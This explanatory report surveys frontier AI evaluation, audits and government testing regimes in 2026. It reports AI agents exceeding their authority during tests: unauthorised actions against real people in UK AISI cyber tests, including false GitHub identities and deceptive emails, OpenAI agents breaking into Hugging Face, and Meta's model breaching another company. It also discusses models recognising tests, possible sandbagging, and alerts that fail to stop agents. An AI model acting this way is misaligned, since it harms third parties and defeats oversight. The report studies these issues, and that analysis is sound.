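UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI made it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Its earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In November 2026, UK AISI tried it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

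| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could break into a more secure network by routes nobody had placed for them.

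No security team was watching the network during the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The head start may have lowered the measured times and costs. The lack of defenders probably matters more, because a noisy attack that works on an undefended test network could set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI also says the results do not reflect the public version of the model, which has its safeguards on.

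### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in a broad comparison of ability rather than a test of one threat. CAISI itself ran the model on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

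To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

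CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. The difference shows up in a selection of the scores:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
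| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | Only to a few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI estimated the model's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits. It published its token limits and the margins of error on the combined scores, but not the number of attempts per task, which would have helped others repeat the work.

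### What does a failed test prove?

Suppose a model fails a task 50 times in a row. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. So with 95% confidence, the evaluator can say only that the success rate is no higher than 5.8%.

A low success rate is weak reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87). But an evaluator who tried the same model 50 times would have a 36% chance of seeing no successes.

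| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 runs about $500,000. A failed run could cost more than a successful one if the agent continues until its budget runs out. For long tasks, an evaluator can therefore afford to rule out a success rate of several per cent but will struggle to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

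UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, produced a real negative result. CAISI (2026) reports that in 41 exercises based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the model never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. By the same arithmetic, its success rate could be as high as 7%. Because the 41 exercises differed, that figure is an average for exercises of this kind, and it holds only if the 41 are typical. NIST argues in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, which would make such assumptions visible.

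A small test can still support a comparison. The best models achieved that outcome in 20 of the 41 exercises on average, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 20 and zero. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, a result that is harder to interpret because the 95% range for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, with a range from 7% to 65%, so those attempts alone do not show which model is better.

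This arithmetic assumes the attempts are independent. If the evaluator forgot to install a program the task requires, all 50 attempts will fail for that reason, and so would another 1,000. The evaluator would then learn more by varying the set-up than by repeating the test.

### Why is a score a lower bound?

A model's score measures what it did with one evaluator's prompts, tools and budget. Someone with better prompts and tools or a larger budget might get more out of the model, so the score is a lower bound on its ability at those tasks, unless cheating or leaked questions have inflated it. The score may still overstate the danger in the real world, where there are defenders.

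The most common reason for a score that is too low is that the evaluators did too little to draw out the model's abilities. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro one million weighted tokens for each cybersecurity exercise, and UK AISI allowed up to 100 million for a cyber range. An exercise is much shorter than a range and the two bodies may count tokens differently, but a cap can still hide an ability that takes more tokens to reach. Evaluators address this by switching off safeguards, setting a generous token budget and plotting performance against tokens used. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the budget limited the score.

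Short access periods make careful elicitation harder. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access* notes that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and UK AISI had four to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Evaluators can partly compensate by preparing tests in advance, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, but they cannot prepare for a model's unexpected behavior. Developers respond that longer access delays releases, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluator has tested an outdated version.

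Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range, but within about a month UK AISI found that a newer version of the model finished it in three of ten attempts. A report of a failed test therefore needs to give the date and exact version number, and a developer that keeps training the model needs to have it tested again.

Leaked questions, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, the model may have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a public programming test but 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private one. Leaked questions could explain the drop, but other models' scores dropped too, so PortBench is probably also harder. Evaluators keep some tasks secret to prevent leaks, but outsiders then cannot check whether those tasks are any good. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which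 stopped it from picking those that suited a conclusion.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or look for a way to cheat. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about them, such as whether the purpose seemed to be getting useful work done or assessing the model.

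The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The real transcripts came from public sources, so the models might do better or worse on a developer's actual traffic.

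These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as intended) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

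A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem for capability tests than for tests of good behaviour. A model can behave well just because it is being tested, but it cannot break into Zero Energy without the necessary skill unless it finds a way to cheat. It could still deliberately underperform (sandbag), which would further weaken negative results, already the weakest evidence from these tests.

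Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a test's recognition score next to its results, so that readers can discount tests that are easy to spot. Other researchers have changed a model's internal activity so that the model behaves in a test as it does with real users. This might work better, but outside evaluators would need white-box access, which developers seldom give them.

### Tests that models outgrow

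A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on one of these benchmarks, although it was more than 500 points behind on the combined scale.

Evaluators are also running out of long, difficult tasks. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

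Evaluators have responded by making harder tests. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one task, a model has to design a new evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks should stay useful for longer, but people have to judge the answers, which is slower and less exact than automatic marking.

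The other response is to rely less on tests. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and ran only a few tests itself. This is a sensible use of ten days, but it makes an outside evaluator more dependent on the developer's word just as the models become more dangerous.

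### How does an audit differ from a capability test?

A capability test could show how well the model behind the waterworks agent finds stray passwords. An audit could also check the developer's claims, including whether its staff act on alerts and whether the model it submitted for testing is the one it sells.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

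| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
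| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, staff interviews and records of past incidents | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
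| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 with heavy investment. They think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

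The example conclusion for AAL-1, "no evidence" after three weeks, is easy to misread. It is compatible with the success rates in the table of failures above, and an auditor at this level accepts most of the company's statements without checking them.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was roughly at AAL-1. METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, using much more internal information, according to its November 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.2. The depth of access was closer to AAL-2, but the assessment covered only that question, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

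### Who pays, who chooses and who edits?

METR took no fee for its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 or for its Hugging Face inquiry. But audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so donations may not cover every important model. Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay for audits below AAL-3 if the auditors disclose it, but would require other funding from AAL-3 up. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

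Public funding does not guarantee an evaluator access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The companies may have refused for reasons other than avoiding scrutiny, since UK AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident and resumed most of its work only around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, UK AISI, 2026). By November, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

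Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had seen sensitive information. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but METR wrote the first drafts and signed off on the final texts. METR discloses these terms at the top of each post. According to Newsroom America, METR's deeper study of Anthropic was published with heavy redactions.

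Evaluators with deeper access tend to redact more from their reports because they see more secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. That would help only if the regulator had the staff to understand the full report and the power to act on it.

CAISI avoided these problems with DeepSeek V4 Pro because it could download the model, choose its own tests and publish without the developer's approval. But an evaluator can do this only with open-weight models, and by CAISI's measure the best Chinese ones trail the American frontier by about eight months.

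## Who evaluates frontier models today, and on what authority?

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. An evaluator who wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Government testers in the United States and Britain depend on consent, as do private evaluators such as METR. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but has had that power only since 2 August 2026. China requires tests of chatbots offered to the public, mainly to control their content.

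### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI belongs to NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. It gets access to closed models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, giving CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

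The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or to hold back a release after a bad result. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' partnerships with CAISI as evidence that many parts of a national safety framework already exist. CAISI provides expertise and a working relationship with the companies, but a framework would also need rules for what happens after a worrying test.

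Money is another limit. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That would roughly match UK AISI, which reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a second evaluation route, led by the security agencies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that Trump had scrapped the Biden administration's review of powerful models 17 months earlier. The Biden order required developers to share their safety test results, but participation under the new order is voluntary.

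The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". Agencies assess its hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
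3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the framework. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, it could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

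An earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration abandoned it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final order also rules out using this process to require a licence or preclearance for new models.

Companies may still feel they have little choice. TechTarget (2026) says it is not known whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts.

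The government also has a much stronger tool in export controls, which it placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market until the government and Anthropic had strengthened their security. An executive order that same month disclaimed any licensing power, but the controls showed that the government could keep a model from customers by other means. Export controls are still a poor substitute for a rule about evaluations, because they are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers and set no safety test that a developer can prepare for.

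Forlini also reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. Two days later, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models internally with their filters switched off, so it would be unfair to blame the government's review. But a review tied to release does little about what a company does with a model it has not yet released, such as the second one here.

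### The framework that the White House would not publish

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, they presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but said they did not plan to publish it. What the public knows comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives these reported terms:

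- the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although a source said that neither term had a clear definition
- companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, rather than early versions
- officials from several agencies carry out the review
- the models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on access by the company's own employees
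- open-weight models appear to be left out

The limit on employees' access could be the most useful of these terms, because it would restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model for up to a month. But it would start only when the model was nearly finished, and OpenAI's agents were misbehaving during tests well before that stage.

Smaller companies and open-weight developers object that a few dominant firms helped shape rules that others cannot read. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. But being left out also spares these developers a burden, so the overall effect on competition is uncertain.

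The exclusion also means the framework does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. This matters less than it seems, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer and CAISI can download their models anyway, though only after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. In September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, including R Street, wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. They argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules, and that the government was gaining power to restrict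 public access to models without public oversight.

There are good security reasons to withhold part of the framework. If the benchmark's tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, and the results would mean little. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses in computer networks the NSA knows about. Even the threshold could be worth hiding, since a company might adjust a model to fall just below it. In their letter, the advocates concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

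These security reasons do not justify keeping the whole document secret, because none of them applies to the procedure. The White House could, without helping any attacker, say which officials review a model, how a company becomes a trusted partner and what happens if a test finds something alarming. UK AISI already makes a similar distinction by publishing the results of its cyber ranges but not the solutions. Forlini found it unclear whether the administration's motive was security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

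### The accord of 29 September

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a public accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company promised:

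1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
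4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify

The third layer is limited because the accord requires an outsider to check each company's controls but lets the company decide how strict those controls are. Suppose the developer of the waterworks agent has a control that raises an alert whenever the agent uses a password outside its task. An auditor could truthfully report that the alert works as intended, even if the agent can still stop the pumps before anyone reads it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but staff let the test continue.

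A company could therefore keep this promise without commissioning any third-party capability evaluations. Checking that controls operate as described is ordinary work for firms that audit computer security, and it doesn't require skill at elicitation. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, the chief executive of one such firm, Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is fair. The accord calls for independence but doesn't define it.

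The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, which had adopted its charter in October, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
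| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls within the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

The auditors will have little to audit at first, because the standards can arrive a month after the auditors start. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit takes months, so the January board meetings will probably come too early for one.

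The White House's account in December also changed the auditor's job slightly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the job as "to monitor model safety", which could include testing the models themselves. The accord mentions only the controls, so a company that wants a cheap audit will rely on the accord's wording.

Opinions differ on whether the accord will change anything without penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. The accord states that turning its steps into law over time may make sense. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already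 taken or promised some of the steps. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents.

Trump spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force now oversees the voluntary safety accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it warned developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the accord gives it no sanctions to back this warning.

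Other laws may give the promises some legal force. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company would therefore take a legal risk by publicly claiming to have passed an audit it had failed, but probably not by quietly hiring a lenient auditor.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of a government department. It has no statutory power to access models, and a company that refuses access faces no penalty. The institute relies on its relationships with developers, who value its technical skill and its links to Britain's security services. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra this way in November, but OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly kept new models from it two months earlier.

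UK AISI's influence comes mainly from the reports it publishes. Those on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gave results, costs and the limits of the tests, so that foreign governments and companies defending their networks could use them. AISI does not certify models as safe or tell developers whether to release them.

UK AISI has also had to publish a failure of its own. Nolan reports its finding that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating false identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It has since worked on network controls and real-time monitoring. A public body that asks developers for their most dangerous models needs security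 at least as good as theirs, and for a time in 2026 UK AISI gave developers a good reason to refuse access.

### The European Union

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has obtained from the provider is not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to the same maximum as one that fails to report a serious incident.

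If an evaluation produces a bad result, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request safeguards and, if necessary, to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal would work well for a model that customers reach through the company's servers, but much less well for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the office doesn't have to test every model. The office starts by asking for information, and according to the Commission, its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic had reached only that stage by early December. If the companies' answers are inadequate, the office could then evaluate their models.

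The Commission may also negotiate for access to a model, as it did when it made a deal with Anthropic for Mythos. Negotiating is probably quicker than making a formal demand, but it allows the company to attach conditions.

Routine testing falls to the companies, under the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

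- The company can show that the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator, despite an early search that includes a public call open for 20 business days.

The first exception is sensible for a minor update, but a series of small updates can add up to a large change. The second is a realistic response to the shortage of evaluators, though it gives companies less reason to help end the shortage. In both cases, the company first decides whether the exception applies and explains its decision in a report that it normally sends to the AI Office by the time of release. The office can challenge the explanation, but by then the model is usually on the market.

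### China

China comes closest to requiring a test before release, although for a different purpose. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the cyberspace authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most chatbots.

The company tests its own model or pays a third party to do so, and the authorities can run their own checks before they accept the registration. Under 2024 requirements from the national cybersecurity standards committee, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. In a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of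 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

These tests check what a chatbot will write when asked. A model could pass all of them and still be able to take over a company's network. They also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer could use a model internally, or offer it only abroad, without registering it.

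The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and foreign models for hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control. These tests are research, and a bad result does not by itself keep a model off the market. China has the strictest checkpoint of any country described here, but it does not test for the abilities that most worry Western evaluators.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators have no legal authority. They work under contracts or informal agreements, and their funding differs:

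- METR, a US non-profit that takes no fees from developers, lives on donations.
- Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with grants from donors, specialises in deception by models.
- Irregular is a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for developers. It announced $80 million from investors in 2025.
- SecureBio, another non-profit, tests how much models know about dangerous biology.

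METR is more credible because it does not depend on fees, but its capacity therefore depends on donors. Irregular can grow with demand, but the developers are its customers.

Relying on a few suppliers is risky because one error can affect every developer that uses the same supplier or copies the same set-up. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a hacking test because Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. Irregular described this as the same type of mistake Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Outside evaluators can cause incidents as well as detect hazards, and none of the arrangements described here requires them to have a licence.

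The accord requires six companies to hire an auditor by the end of December, which will test the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so all six would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size. Skilled people are much scarcer than money, and staff who audit a developer's controls in January will not be available to test its next model.

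### Does any law require an outside audit?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with a new model. It does not require them to use any, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

Illinois seems to go further by requiring yearly outside audits. The Chinese commentary in Huxiu lists these audits among the duties in American state laws, and the most likely source is Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. If so, it will be the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. But an audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan does not have to include any test of what its models can do.

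The EU's AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk products, such as many medical devices that contain AI, but Article 55 lets the provider of a general-purpose model do the required evaluations itself. Only the voluntary Code of Practice has a rule on external evaluators for these models. A company that has not signed it, such as Meta, can try to show in some other way that its own testing is good enough.

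### Who can demand a test, and who can refuse?

| Arrangement | Who can demand a test? | Who can refuse? | Can a result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI's agreements | Nobody | The developer | No |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | The developer | Not under the order; the government has used export controls separately |
| US: September accord | Nobody; companies have promised to hire an auditor | A signatory, at some cost to its reputation | Only if the company decides to stop |
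| UK: UK AISI | Nobody | The developer | No |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | The AI Office, under set conditions | Nobody lawfully; a refusal can bring a fine | Yes; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after release |
| EU: Code of Practice | The AI Office can challenge a signatory that uses no external evaluator | Companies that have not signed, and signatories that qualify for an exception | Signatories promise not to release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable |
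| China: 2023 rules on generative AI | The cyberspace authorities | No provider of a covered public service | Yes, for public services in mainland China, mainly because of content |
| Private evaluators | Nobody | The developer or the evaluator | No |

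## Can one country rely on another country's evaluation?

A country can already use another's finding that an AI model has a dangerous ability, because it can check the evidence. It has much less reason to accept another's finding that a model lacks such an ability. The International Network has worked on common testing methods since November 2024, but no member is known to accept another's result in place of its own test.

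### What has the International Network done?

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name, as the American and British institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the Network's evolving priorities as the official reason. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

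The new name suits a narrower job. Members can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on what level of it is acceptable, which makes it easier for governments with different politics to remain members. But a country without its own laboratory would probably also want help deciding what level is acceptable.

Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, intends to advocate for US interests in the Network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

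UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. For example, the members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled what information evaluators should share.

Their first guide to good practice followed in July. It advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results only on another, since otherwise the score partly reflects the adjustment. The guide does not cover tests of agents in depth, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results, so the shared method does not yet cover much of what matters in a test like Zero Energy. The guide says many of its practices also suit agents, and the members plan to work on agents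 next (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

### Do different institutes get the same answer?

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. All three were mainly about method, and only the pilot compared several institutes' scores.

#### The pilot, November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores for two public benchmarks:

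| Institute | GSM8K (school maths problems) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading questions, F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States even used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on output length and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore marked 10.1% of the answers wrong in its first run and 3.8% after the correction, so about six in ten of the errors first recorded came from the test rather than the model.

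The remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States could just barely be due to chance if the published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt affected the score. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving its instructions, and its score was more than nine points above Britain's. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two.

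#### Ten languages, February 2025

Every member except the United States took part in the next exercise. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) had already reported concerns about the American institute's future.

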